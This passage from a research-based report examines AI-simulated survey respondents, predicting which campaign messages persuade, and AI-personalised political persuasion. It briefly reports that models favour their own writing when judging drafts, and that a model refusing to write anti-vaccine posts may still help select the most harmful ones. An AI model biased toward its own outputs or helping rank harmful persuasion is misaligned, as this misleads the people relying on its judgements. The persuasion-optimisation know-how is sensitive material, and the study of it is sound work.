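The simulation did slightly worse. One extra winner in 14 is too small a difference to show which method is better, but the difference in typical error is more informative. The square of the typical error equals the square of the average lean plus the variance around it, so the two sources of error can be separated. If neither method had leaned towards a party on average, their typical errors would have been about 6.0 and 5.1 points. The simulation's stronger Republican lean therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap in squared error. One plausible cause is that the personas started from 2024, when Republicans did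 well, and the model had no information about how far voters had moved since.

Morris and colleagues also compared the simulated votes of different groups with a large survey of actual voters, the CNN Voter Poll. The simulation got the direction of the divides right, with a correlation of 0.79 between simulated and real differences, but made them too small. The errors were largest for young voters, independents who lean to neither party and people who had not voted in 2024, groups that include many of the people campaigns most want to persuade. GPT-3 had also done worst with independents, even though models improved greatly at most other tasks in the six years between the two elections. The difficulty probably lies in the persona. A description such as "Independent, 24, did not vote last time" contains very little information about how someone will vote, and a better model can't supply the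 missing information.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Freezing the forecasts before the election limits how much that interest could have affected them, but the company chose the model, the prompt and the personas, and someone selling simulations might have chosen better ones. Real polls also vary widely in quality. In *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, Stevenson (2026) compared five polling organisations' final surveys in up to six toss-up Senate races and found average errors ranging from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson. Those are simple averages for later polls in fewer races, so they can't be compared directly with the 8.3, but they suggest that a careful pollster working close to the election can do far better than either column of the table.

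The simulation also depended on human respondents, because it took the numbers of Republicans and Democrats in 2026 from Pew's surveys. If simulated polls replaced real ones, they would lose the data that keeps them roughly accurate.

### Why simulated groups come out too uniform

People who fit the same description still disagree with one another. Suppose 70 out of 100 retired, churchgoing, conservative men in a small town oppose a carbon tax. A model that gives each simulated man the most likely answer will have all 100 oppose it, which erases the disagreement within the group. If only 30 out of 100 young urban liberals oppose the tax, the model will have none of them oppose it, and the gap between the two groups will grow from 40 points to 100.

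Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured this effect. They built 14,000 personas, each based on one respondent to the European Social Survey in 28 countries, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 questions on topics such as trust, immigration and climate. They calculated how much of the variation in answers the persona accounts for. The table sets the total variation in real people's answers at 1. The first row comes from the paper, and the others are approximate values derived from its figures.

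| Variation in answers | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounted for by the persona | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Everything else | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

People's profiles account for about a fifth of the variation in their answers. The rest comes from experience, temperament, mood and recent reading. The models have little to substitute for these influences, and their answers depend on the profile two to three times as much as they should, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. This explains how simulated samples can vary too little overall yet exaggerate the differences between groups, as Bisbee and colleagues found.

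The simulated answers matched the typical answer for a profile more closely than real people's answers did (a correlation of 0.59 for Gemini, against 0.44 for real people). But they correlated only 0.28 with the answers of the person whose profile the model was given. Averages of such answers can look good even when nearly every individual answer is a guess at what that type of person would say.

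Running the model repeatedly with the same persona restores little of the missing variety. Its answers varied only 12% as much as those of real people with the same profile. A longer persona doesn't necessarily help either, because the models rely on a few details close in meaning to the question. When the researchers withheld the most influential detail, the next one took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. Post-training may be partly responsible for the lack of variety, since earlier research found that it makes models' outputs less diverse, but Suchecki and Florès did not test that.

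For a campaign, the exaggerated gaps between groups may be more harmful than the missing variety. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested two Claude and two Llama models on American and international surveys. In one American example, politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in one model's answers. Across questions, the models inflated the gaps between groups two to fourfold, and a team using them to choose which group to target would have picked the wrong one in 50% to 72% of cases. Larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew study, also found that simulated respondents exaggerated differences between groups and answered some questions almost unanimously.

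The Senate test found the opposite, with gaps that were too small. The studies used different models, questions and prompts, so it is hard to be sure why their results differ. One likely reason is that real people's votes already follow their party very closely, so a model has less room to exaggerate than it does with confidence in banks, which hardly follows party at all. Morris and colleagues also used the model's probabilities, which preserve some of the uncertainty that is lost when each persona gives a single answer.

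Chen and colleagues compared the models with a simple lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics, a comparison many studies lack. On the American questions, the best result for any model was a tie with the table. On the international questions, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions*, Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for reactions to social media posts. Models playing 1,511 Serbian adults predicted whether each would like or dislike a post, and scored 0.29 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary statistical classifier that worked from the text scored 0.36.

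Some evidence is more favourable. Miranda and Balbi (2025), in *Simulating Public Opinion*, gave a small open model the ANES respondents' moral and political attitudes as well as their demographics. It predicted individual answers about as well as a random forest, a standard statistical method trained on other respondents' answers, and came closer to the overall distribution of opinion. Matching the forest's accuracy is impressive because the model had no such training. Its better match to the distribution is less impressive, because statistical predictors also compress variation. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, found this compression when they compared four statistical methods with four language models on European attitudes to AI. They also found that several of the language models kept much of the real ordering of age and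 education groups, even where the levels were wrong.

### Correcting a simulated sample with a human one

A researcher who surveys even a few hundred real people can measure the simulation's error and subtract it. Suppose the model estimates that 60% of the whole population supports a policy. The researcher asks 500 randomly chosen people the same question and also simulates their answers. Support is 58% in the simulated answers and 52% in the real ones. The model overestimates support by 6 points in this sample, so the corrected estimate for the population is 54%.

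Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, which Tan and Zrnic (2026) describe in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*. As a formula:

corrected estimate = (average prediction for everyone) − (average of prediction minus real answer, among those asked)

The correction removes the bias whatever its cause, including a model's political lean or an unannounced update. But the 500 people have to be a random sample of the population being studied. If they are unusually interested in politics, the corrected figure will be wrong in the same way as an ordinary poll of them.

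How much the simulation adds depends on how well it predicts individuals. Asking 500 people without a model gives a standard error of about 2.2 points. Adding a very large simulated sample, with a correction that gives the predictions no more weight than their accuracy justifies, can at best reduce the number of real people needed to 1 − *r*² of the original number, where *r* is the correlation between predicted and real answers. The same formula applies when a test asks people before and after a message, but there *r* is the correlation between their two answers. With the correlation of 0.28 that Suchecki and Florès found for attitudes, 500 real people can give the precision of about 540. For vote choice in 2020, Argyle and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.78, which raises that to nearly 1,300. The gain over an ordinary weighted poll would be smaller, because most of that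 correlation comes from knowing each person's party, and pollsters already use party and past votes to weight their samples.

The correction also applies to the whole sample, not to each group within it. If only 50 of the 500 are under 30, the error the researcher measures for young people is uncertain by about 7 points.

Tan and Zrnic address the harder case, in which nobody has asked real people the new question. Their method compares simulated and real answers to similar past questions and uses the errors to shift and widen the margin around the new estimate. In a simple version, if nine out of ten past errors were below 8 points, an estimate of 60% becomes a range of 52% to 68%. They tested this on Bisbee and colleagues' data, using the previous survey wave as the past. Ordinary margins, calculated as if the simulated people were real, were far too narrow and missed the true values, while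 the wider ones covered them about as often as intended.

This works only if the new question resembles the old ones, which is least likely just after a scandal, a war or a change of candidate. Even an accurate margin of error may be too wide to be useful if it is several points, because campaign messages seldom differ in effect by more than one point.

### What simulated respondents are good for

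The best-supported use of simulated answers is preparing a real survey. They can show that a question is ambiguous, that an answer option is missing or that a hypothesis is worth investigating, and if they mislead, the human survey that follows will reveal it. Suchecki and Florès also consider them suitable for exploring the likely direction of opinion and comparing broad segments of a population. The Senate test supports these uses when the divides are large and familiar. Chen and colleagues' results are a reason not to use a simulation to decide which group to spend money on.

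Simulated respondents can't yet replace a poll whose purpose is to find out where opinion stands. Silver Bulletin argues that they never could, because a poll collects new data and a simulation only makes predictions from existing data. That goes a little too far, since a prediction can be useful if its errors are known. But measuring those errors requires someone to keep polling real people, and D'Ecclesiis and colleagues add that a simulation has to be checked for the specific use it will be put to. A simulation may get national averages right and still be useless for comparing groups, or it may rank the groups correctly but misestimate opinion in every one of them.

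Choosing between two messages is a different task from any of these, because a model that overstates support for both by six points could still rank them correctly.

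## Can a model pick the more persuasive message before anyone reads it?

A language model can pick the more persuasive of several messages somewhat better than chance. Across a wide range of experiments, its predictions are about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. They are less accurate when an experiment tests many interventions aimed at the same opinion or behaviour, which is closer to the choice a campaign faces. A weak prediction can still be useful, because it costs almost nothing and the professionals who choose messages today barely beat chance.

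### Predicting a change

Reproducing a poll requires a model to estimate how many people hold an opinion, while choosing a message requires it to estimate how much a text will change that opinion. The researcher therefore simulates an experiment in which some personas receive message A, some message B and some an unrelated text. All of them answer the same question, and the researcher compares the groups' average answers. An error that affects all the groups equally cancels out, which makes this task easier than reproducing a poll in one respect.

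The task is also harder in another way, because the differences are small. Two advertisements for the same candidate often differ in effect by less than a point, and newspapers don't report which one worked better. Retired conservatives and young liberals, by contrast, may be 40 points apart on a carbon tax, and a model can learn that from news coverage. A simulation can therefore reproduce polls well and still be useless for choosing messages. Adding simulated readers averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but if the model responds more strongly to statistics in a message than people do, more readers won't correct that error.

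### What 70 experiments showed

The main evidence is a 2026 *Nature* study by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of people, the experimental texts and the survey questions, and had it answer as those people would. They then calculated each effect by comparing GPT-4's answers across conditions, as they would have with real answers. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the average of many people's forecasts.

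GPT-4's predictions still correlated strongly with the results of studies that nobody had published or posted by the end of its training data, so its accuracy did not come simply from memorizing published results. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also predicted the results well. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for an earlier version of the archive.

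A high correlation between predicted and actual effects across many experiments does not guarantee that a model can rank the messages within one of them. Suppose three messages about an obscure treaty move opinion by 10, 11 and 12 points, and three about abortion move it by 0, 1 and 2. A model that predicts 10 points for every treaty message and 0 for every abortion message would have a correlation of 0.99, but it would not help anyone choose among the treaty messages.

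Megastudies are closer to what a campaign needs, because each is a large experiment that tests many interventions against the same outcome. Ashokkumar and colleagues compared GPT-4's predictions with the results for 606 effects in 15 megastudies. The correlations were lower than in the main archive but comparable to those for experts' pooled predictions. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models may do better.

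*The AI interviewer* describes two other large tests. In one, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, which are effects that depend on another factor, such as a message working only on young people. A campaign that sends everyone the same message needs to predict only the main effect, which is easier. In the other test, language models predicted the results of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78% accuracy.

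### Why the ranking can be right when the sizes are wrong

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. This doesn't necessarily harm the ranking, because doubling every estimate changes neither their order nor their correlation with the true effects. If three messages have true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the predictions are all too high but correlate perfectly with the true effects.

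One likely cause is that a simulated respondent has little information beyond its prompt, which includes the message. Real people skim the message and weigh it against opinions they have held for years. Suchecki and Florès found that models' answers depended on the persona two to three times as much as they should, and a similar over-reliance on the message would make models overestimate its effect.

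People overestimate the effects of messages too. *Politicizing mask-wearing* asked 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople to predict how well seven messages would promote mask-wearing among Democrats and Republicans. Their predictions correlated with the results, but all three groups expected larger effects than the messages had.

Overestimates do more harm when a campaign uses them to plan a test. A campaign that expected a difference of 4 points when the true difference was 2 would recruit only about a quarter of the people it needed. Halving the model's predictions would fix this only if the model exaggerated by the same factor on every subject.

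### How well do people predict?

*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared practitioners' and laypeople's predictions for 172 written political messages with the messages' measured effects. Both groups did barely better than chance, and the practitioners did no better than the laypeople. In AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, Kalla concludes that the people who write these messages have "fairly poor intuitions" about what will persuade.

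Rules of thumb don't help much either. Hewitt and colleagues looked for features that predicted which campaign advertisements worked, but only one of 39 comparisons across types of election was consistent and statistically significant. Pushier advertisements improved opinions of the candidate more but did not consistently win more votes.

These findings seem to conflict with the strong performance of pooled human forecasts in the *Nature* study, probably in part because the 70 experiments differed more from one another than political messages do. Pooling also makes a large difference. A forecaster whose predictions correlate only 0.1 with the truth picks the better of two messages 53% of the time. If forecasters' errors are independent, the average prediction of 100 such people correlates 0.71 with the truth. Real forecasters share many misconceptions, so the true gain is smaller.

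Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, compared GPT-4 with a panel of 119 experts at predicting the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The experts' pooled forecasts had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89, while those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had a correlation of only 0.07.

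A model that matches a panel of 119 experts is useful to a campaign, which would usually have only one or two consultants to ask about a leaflet. Human forecasts are still worth collecting where possible, because Ashokkumar and colleagues found that combining them with the model's was more accurate than using either alone.

### What a weak prediction is worth

A campaign can estimate how much it gains by choosing the draft with the highest predicted effect. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects, and *r* the correlation between predicted and true effects. A draft whose prediction is one standard deviation above the average will on average have a true effect *r* × *s* points above the average. The best-looking of *k* drafts is *m* standard deviations above average, where *m* is the expected maximum of *k* random draws from a standard normal distribution. So:

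expected gain = *r* × *s* × *m*

For 12 drafts, *m* is about 1.63. If *r* is 0.4 and *s* is 1 point, the gain is 0.4 × 1 × 1.63, or about 0.65 points. For 100 drafts, *m* is 2.51 and the gain is about 1.0 point, only about a third of a point more.

The campaign archive gives realistic values for *s*. The table applies the formula to 12 drafts, assuming *r* is 0.4. All figures are percentage points of vote choice, measured immediately after viewing.

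| Advertisements | Average effect | Spread of true effects (*s*) | Gain from the best-looking of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 races | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2020 races below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2020 presidential race | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

These gains are small, but they equal a quarter to two-fifths of an average advertisement's effect. Hewitt and colleagues assume that a typical Senate campaign spends $200 on television advertising for each additional vote, so $1 million buys 5,000 votes. If all advertisements lose the same proportion of their survey effect when they go on air, one that worked a quarter better would win another 1,250 votes for the same money. Cheap predictions would spare poorer campaigns the cost of testing, but most of the benefit would still go to campaigns that can afford to show the chosen message to millions of people.

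The prediction can also be compared with a human test. If a campaign shows each message to a separate group of *n* people and asks their opinion once, afterward, the standard error of each average is about 50/√*n* points. The correlation between test results and true effects is then *s* / √(*s*² + 2,500/*n*). With *s* at 1 point, this reaches 0.4 when *n* is about 480, so the model's ranking would be about as accurate as a test with 5,700 respondents across 12 drafts. That test would cost about $14,000 at the $2.50 per respondent that Hewitt and colleagues assume, or roughly $5,000 if people were asked both before and after reading the message.

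All this depends on *r* among the actual drafts, for the intended audience and at that moment in the campaign, and a model's *r* can vary from one setting to another. The megastudies suggest that it falls when a model has to rank interventions aimed at the same outcome. *s* may also be small, since drafts that one model writes from one instruction tend to resemble each other. In the 2020 races below the presidency, the data were compatible with no difference in persuasiveness between advertisements.

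The formula also assumes that predictions and true effects follow roughly bell-shaped distributions. It measures the gain over a draft picked at random, so a campaign whose staff already choose well will gain less. The 0.65-point gain is an average, and with *r* at 0.4, the draft with the highest predicted effect out of 12 will turn out worse than the average draft about a quarter of the time.

### When the same model writes and judges

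Having one model both write the drafts and choose among them is the cheapest arrangement, but models tend to favour their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models scored their own summaries above other texts that human judges considered equally good. Models trained to better recognise their own writing also favoured it more. The research group Epoch AI gave six newer models tasks from its own work, and reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that these models also preferred their own output to better human work.

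Neither study measured persuasion, but the same bias in a message test would do the most harm when a campaign compares the model's drafts with a person's, because the model might reject a more persuasive human message. If the model wrote all the drafts, a uniform bonus for its own style would not change their ranking.

A model that judges only its own drafts may already have used the same judgement to write them. If it rates messages with statistics as more persuasive, every draft will contain statistics, and the drafts will differ mainly in ways whose effects it can't predict. In the example above, the variation that the model can predict has a standard deviation of *r* × *s*, or 0.4 points. If using the same judgement to write the drafts halves that, the gain from choosing among 12 drafts falls from 0.65 points to 0.33.

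Using a different model as the judge should reduce both problems, though models trained on similar text may share misconceptions. Developers can also train a judge on the results of persuasion experiments, which at least ties its scores to changes in real people's opinions.

### Combining simulated readers with real ones

A campaign can also run a human experiment and use the simulation to make its estimates more precise. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses how calibration against human answers can make simulated effects valid. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data in social science experiments* works out the statistics for experiments where the researcher has predictions for everyone but real answers from only some people.

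The method extends the correction for simulated polls. Suppose support in the full simulation is 60% without the message and 66% with it, a predicted effect of 6 points. Among the people who also gave real answers, the simulation overstates support by 7 points in the control group and by 10 in the group that read the message. The simulation therefore exaggerates the message's effect by 3 points, so the corrected effect is 3 points. Under the right design, the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

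As with simulated polls, however, poor predictions only slightly reduce the number of respondents a test needs. Asking each person's opinion both before and after the message reduces it far more. So the model is likely to be more useful for choosing which drafts to test on people than for making those tests smaller.

### Rules for simulated focus groups

Novelli and colleagues propose rules for when a political party may rely on simulation, starting from the purpose of the research. If the party wants to learn how voters make sense of an issue, the rules require a live group led by a person, even when the stakes are low. Simulated participants agree too readily, drift away from their personas and lose minority views. Novelli tells Karpas that models imitate average behaviour well but miss the outliers, who can shift other people's opinions.

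If the party only wants to compare messages or see how they stand up to attack, it may use a simulation. The evidence it needs depends on how much damage a mistake would do.

| What the party will do with the result | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Brainstorm internally | Personas invented in a prompt, or personas that draw on voter data |
| Make a reversible decision, such as how to allocate staff | A simulation that uses voter data, with a quick check by real people where possible |
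| Buy advertising or target voters | A simulation checked by real people to suggest what to test, then live groups or experiments before the decision |

In an invented example, a party simulates swing voters' reactions to three messages. Message A ranks first in the simulation and B second, but B gets the strongest emotional response in three live focus groups, so the party chooses B. The party then simulates an opponent's attack on B, finds that voters may worry about the cost, rewrites the message and tests it on another live group.

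This order of work is sensible, but the final check is weak because a focus group can show that people like B but not that B changes more minds than A. The rules also allow an experiment as the human check, and a party about to spend heavily on advertising should run one.

Novelli and colleagues also worry that a party faction could keep commissioning simulations until one supports its position, so they recommend that one team order the research and another interpret it. They also worry that a party that stops running live groups may lose the people who can tell polite agreement from real enthusiasm.

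However accurate the simulation, they would ban parties from simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party, refining messages meant to keep people from voting, or using simulated groups to improve disinformation. They accept that such bans would need enforcing. Model developers' safeguards may not stop these uses either. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone pick the most harmful from an existing set.

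## Does fitting an argument to the individual make it more persuasive?

Fitting an argument to the individual seems to make it slightly more persuasive on average. In the largest test, models moved opinion by 8.5 points without information about the person they were talking to, and by 0.43 points more with it. Some experiments report much larger gains, but most of those measured how much people liked a message, or compared a message that suited them with one written for somebody else. Neither method shows whether tailoring is more persuasive than sending everyone a campaign's best general argument.

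Campaigns can personalize messages, which they call microtargeting, in three ways. They can choose which prewritten message to send each voter. They can have a model write a new message based on the voter's data, such as age, party and religion. Or they can have a model talk with the voter and adapt its arguments as the replies reveal what the voter cares about. Campaigns used the first method long before language models existed, but only a model can write to millions of people individually or answer them all.

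### What limits the gain

Personalization helps only to the extent that people respond differently to the same message. Suppose an electorate has two groups of equal size. Message A moves group 1 by 4 points and group 2 by 2, and message B does the reverse. Sending either message to everyone moves opinion by 3 points on average, while sending each group the message that works better on it moves opinion by 4. If the two effects are 3.1 and 2.9 instead, targeting adds only 0.1 points.

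Putting voters in the wrong group reduces the gain further. In the first example, a campaign that puts 75% of voters in the right group gets 3.5 points (0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2). One that puts half in the right group gets 3, the same as with no targeting.

The formula for choosing among drafts, *r* × *s* × *m*, also applies here, with *s* now measuring how much the messages' relative effects vary from person to person and *r* how well the campaign predicts that variation. If 12 messages work equally well on average, *s* is half a point and *r* is 0.4, then sending each person the message predicted to work best on them gains about a third of a point. Knowing who is easier to persuade in general helps a campaign decide whom to contact, but not which message to send them.

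There is reason to think that *s* is small in politics. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites research in which political messages moved people of different backgrounds in broadly similar ways. Finding out which message suits whom is also expensive. To detect that message A's lead over message B is one point larger in one half of the electorate than in the other, a campaign needs four times as many people as it needs to detect a one-point lead overall.

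Choosing which prewritten message to show someone can still increase persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts describe a 2023 study by Tappin and colleagues, the most extensive at the time, in which targeting by demographic and political attributes outperformed untargeted strategies, though the advantage depended on the issue. According to MIT News, targeting by one attribute worked as well as targeting by several, such as ideology, age and moral values.

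A model that writes a new message for each voter does so without testing it. It uses a description of the voter to predict what will convince them, so its tailoring can be no better than its predictions about such people.

### The evidence for large gains

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported seven small experiments with 1,788 participants in total. They had GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular psychological traits, such as one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants marked on a scale which of the two they found more effective, then took a personality test. Extraverts tended to prefer the extravert's advertisement. In another experiment, participants divided 100 points among five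 speeches on climate action, each written for a different moral outlook. People who put more weight on loyalty, fairness or authority gave more points to the matching speech, but those who put more weight on purity or care did not. Across all the experiments, 20 of 33 tests of whether people preferred messages matched to their traits were statistically significant.

Participants in the experiments rated the speeches or said how much they would give to the speaker's campaign. None of the experiments measured whether anyone changed their mind about climate policy. Participants who saw only one speech rated it more effective if it matched their politics, but they did not offer significantly more money.

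Six of the seven experiments also compared messages written for one type of person with messages written for another. Only the last, with 297 participants, included generic advertisements. Personalized advertisements for a weekend in Rome raised the price people said they would pay by $117, or by $58 when the same people judged both versions. Personalizing advertisements for Nike sneakers had no significant effect on the price people said they would pay or on their ratings.

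Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied political advertisements and a single trait, openness to experience. In four studies, about 2,850 British participants rated the persuasiveness of ten political advertisements from 1 to 5. A separate model had scored each advertisement for its appeal to open people. With real Facebook advertisements, each extra standard deviation of mismatch between advertisement and reader lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08. When ChatGPT rewrote advertisements to suit more or less open people, the drop was only 0.03. With GPT-3 it was 0.01 and not quite significant.

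Simchon and colleagues calculate that removing the typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000, enough to decide a close election. But they count people as persuaded if they rate the advertisement above the middle of the scale. They justify this with a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions. That correlation could arise because people give high ratings to messages they already agree with, and ratings are a poor guide to which of two messages persuades more. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pop-up warnings protect people against personality-matched advertisements. If it also measured persuasion with ratings, the same caution applies.

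*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for a large gain, because it measured opinions before and after debates and tested the same model with and without personal data. In the study, 900 Americans held ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each argued for a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

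When GPT-4 had these facts, participants who debated it had 81.2% higher odds of ending up in greater agreement with their opponent than participants in ordinary debates between two people (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 21.9%, and human opponents with the facts lowered them by 15.7%, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The paper also reports that personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties, which is the same result converted from odds to a probability (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644).

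The 81.2% combines the effect of replacing a human opponent with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 facts about the person it is debating. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219, the odds ratio for plain GPT-4 compared with a human opponent, isolates the second effect. The odds are about 49% higher with the personalized version than with plain GPT-4. If half of the people who debated plain GPT-4 reached a certain level of agreement, about 60% would reach it with the personalized version. That would be a large gain, but each version took part in only 150 debates, and the reported P value of 0.04 implies a 95% confidence interval from almost no difference to more than double the odds.

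A debate is also an unusual setting for persuasion. Participants had to argue for a side, and in every condition except personalized GPT-4 they tended to become more convinced of that side. So the human debaters whom GPT-4 outperformed were, on average, not persuading their opponents. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between the arguments GPT-4 wrote with personal facts about its opponent and those it wrote without them. They suspect that it used the facts to choose which issues to raise, but did not establish this.

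### The evidence for small gains or none

Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether GPT-4's messages were more persuasive when tailored to the reader. The 8,587 American participants reported ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation, party and ideology. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four issues while the participant waited. Some participants read a message based on one to nine of their own attributes, some read one based on incorrect attributes, and some read a generic message written without personal data. A control group read nothing. The table gives the persuasive effects in percentage points.

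| Issue | Correct attributes | No personal data | Incorrect attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The generic messages did significantly better than the correctly tailored ones on China and NATO, but the average difference across the four issues was not significant. Each additional attribute added 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and no attribute was more useful than another.

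One possible reason is that the best arguments for a policy are the same for nearly everyone, so a model that looks for an argument to suit a 60-year-old Baptist may miss a better one. Another possible reason is that GPT-4's assumptions about the Baptist are wrong. If GPT-4 relies on profiles as heavily as the models that Suchecki and Florès tested, it will write for a stereotype that many real readers don't fit.

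In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on the place of teachers' political views in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing opinion, though some participants started out neutral. It used a generic message, a message tailored to the participant's background and views, a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly, or a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing. Most of these approaches moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither the tailored message nor the direct conversation, in which GPT-4 also had the participant's background, clearly beat the generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest approach, and it had no significant effect on immigration opinions.

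Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize the main argument of each text in one sentence, then compared the summaries. GPT-4 had presented the tailored messages differently from the generic ones, but their core arguments were largely the same, which may explain why tailoring added so little. Using the same argument for everyone may be sensible if one argument is best for most people.

The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, a study of conversations with 76,977 British adults. They tried three methods of personalization:

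- They put the participant's initial opinion, from 0 to 100, and a written explanation of it into the model's prompt.
- They trained models on earlier conversations together with those opinions and explanations and nine demographic and political facts.
- They gave the same information to a reward model, which picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive for that person.

Personalization added 0.43 points when pooled across methods, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The interval excludes zero, but the gain is only about 5% of the 8.5 points that conversations achieved without personalization. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

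The 0.43-point estimate covers only the gain from having information about participants before the conversation starts. Models without that information could still respond to what participants typed, so the estimate excludes any gain from adapting during the conversation.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compared tailored messages with different things. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, NATO messages fitted to the reader's correct attributes beat messages fitted to incorrect ones by a significant 4.7 points, but the generic message beat both. Testing only the two fitted messages would have suggested a large benefit from personalization. Most of Matz and colleagues' tests, and all of Simchon and colleagues', lacked a generic message, so the preference they found for matched messages could come from mismatched ones putting people off.

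A study of charity appeals supports this explanation. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, had GPT-4.5 and humans write short social media posts for cancer charities, and let participants split a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. In the second experiment, with 642 participants, people rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts 4.93 out of 7 and its generic posts 4.94, but rated posts tailored to someone unlike them 4.55. The first experiment, with 658 participants, showed the same pattern.

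The results for donations were less consistent. In the first experiment, tailored posts, including those by human writers, did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, tailored posts drew donations of 13.7% of the bonus and generic posts drew 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so the change must be due to chance, the new participants or the new human writers.

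It also matters which outcome a study measures, because people can warm to a message or its sender without being persuaded by the argument. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language and personality in conversations about giving to charity. The changes affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect their donations.

Sample size explains much of the remaining disagreement between the studies. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points. They would have needed about 12 times as many participants, or some 22,000 per experiment, to detect a difference of 0.43 points. A rough calculation from the P value gives Hackenburg and Margetts' average difference a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 points in favour of the generic message to 0.8 points in favour of the tailored one. Both null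 results are therefore compatible with a half-point gain from tailoring. Salvi and colleagues' result is only just compatible with a gain that small. Small experiments that find a statistically significant effect tend to overstate it, because a smaller estimate would not have been significant.

### Would better data help?

Teeny and Matz responded to Hackenburg and Margetts' null result by arguing that GPT-4 had barely tailored its messages and that "simple sociodemographics" were the wrong data to give it. They would have used psychological characteristics. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accept that the tailoring was slight and that other methods might work better. But they point out that attributes such as party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes and are the data campaigns have on file.

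Later evidence weakens the case that limited personal data explains the null result, but does not settle the argument. Salvi and colleagues found their large effect using demographic facts much like those Hackenburg and Margetts had used without success. The *Science* study gave models each participant's own explanation of their view on the issue, which is more directly useful than a personality score, yet personalization still added less than a point. That study did not test personality traits, however, and how a model uses its data may matter more than how much it has. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several traits at once, it wrote a separate sentence for each, so they went back to using one trait.

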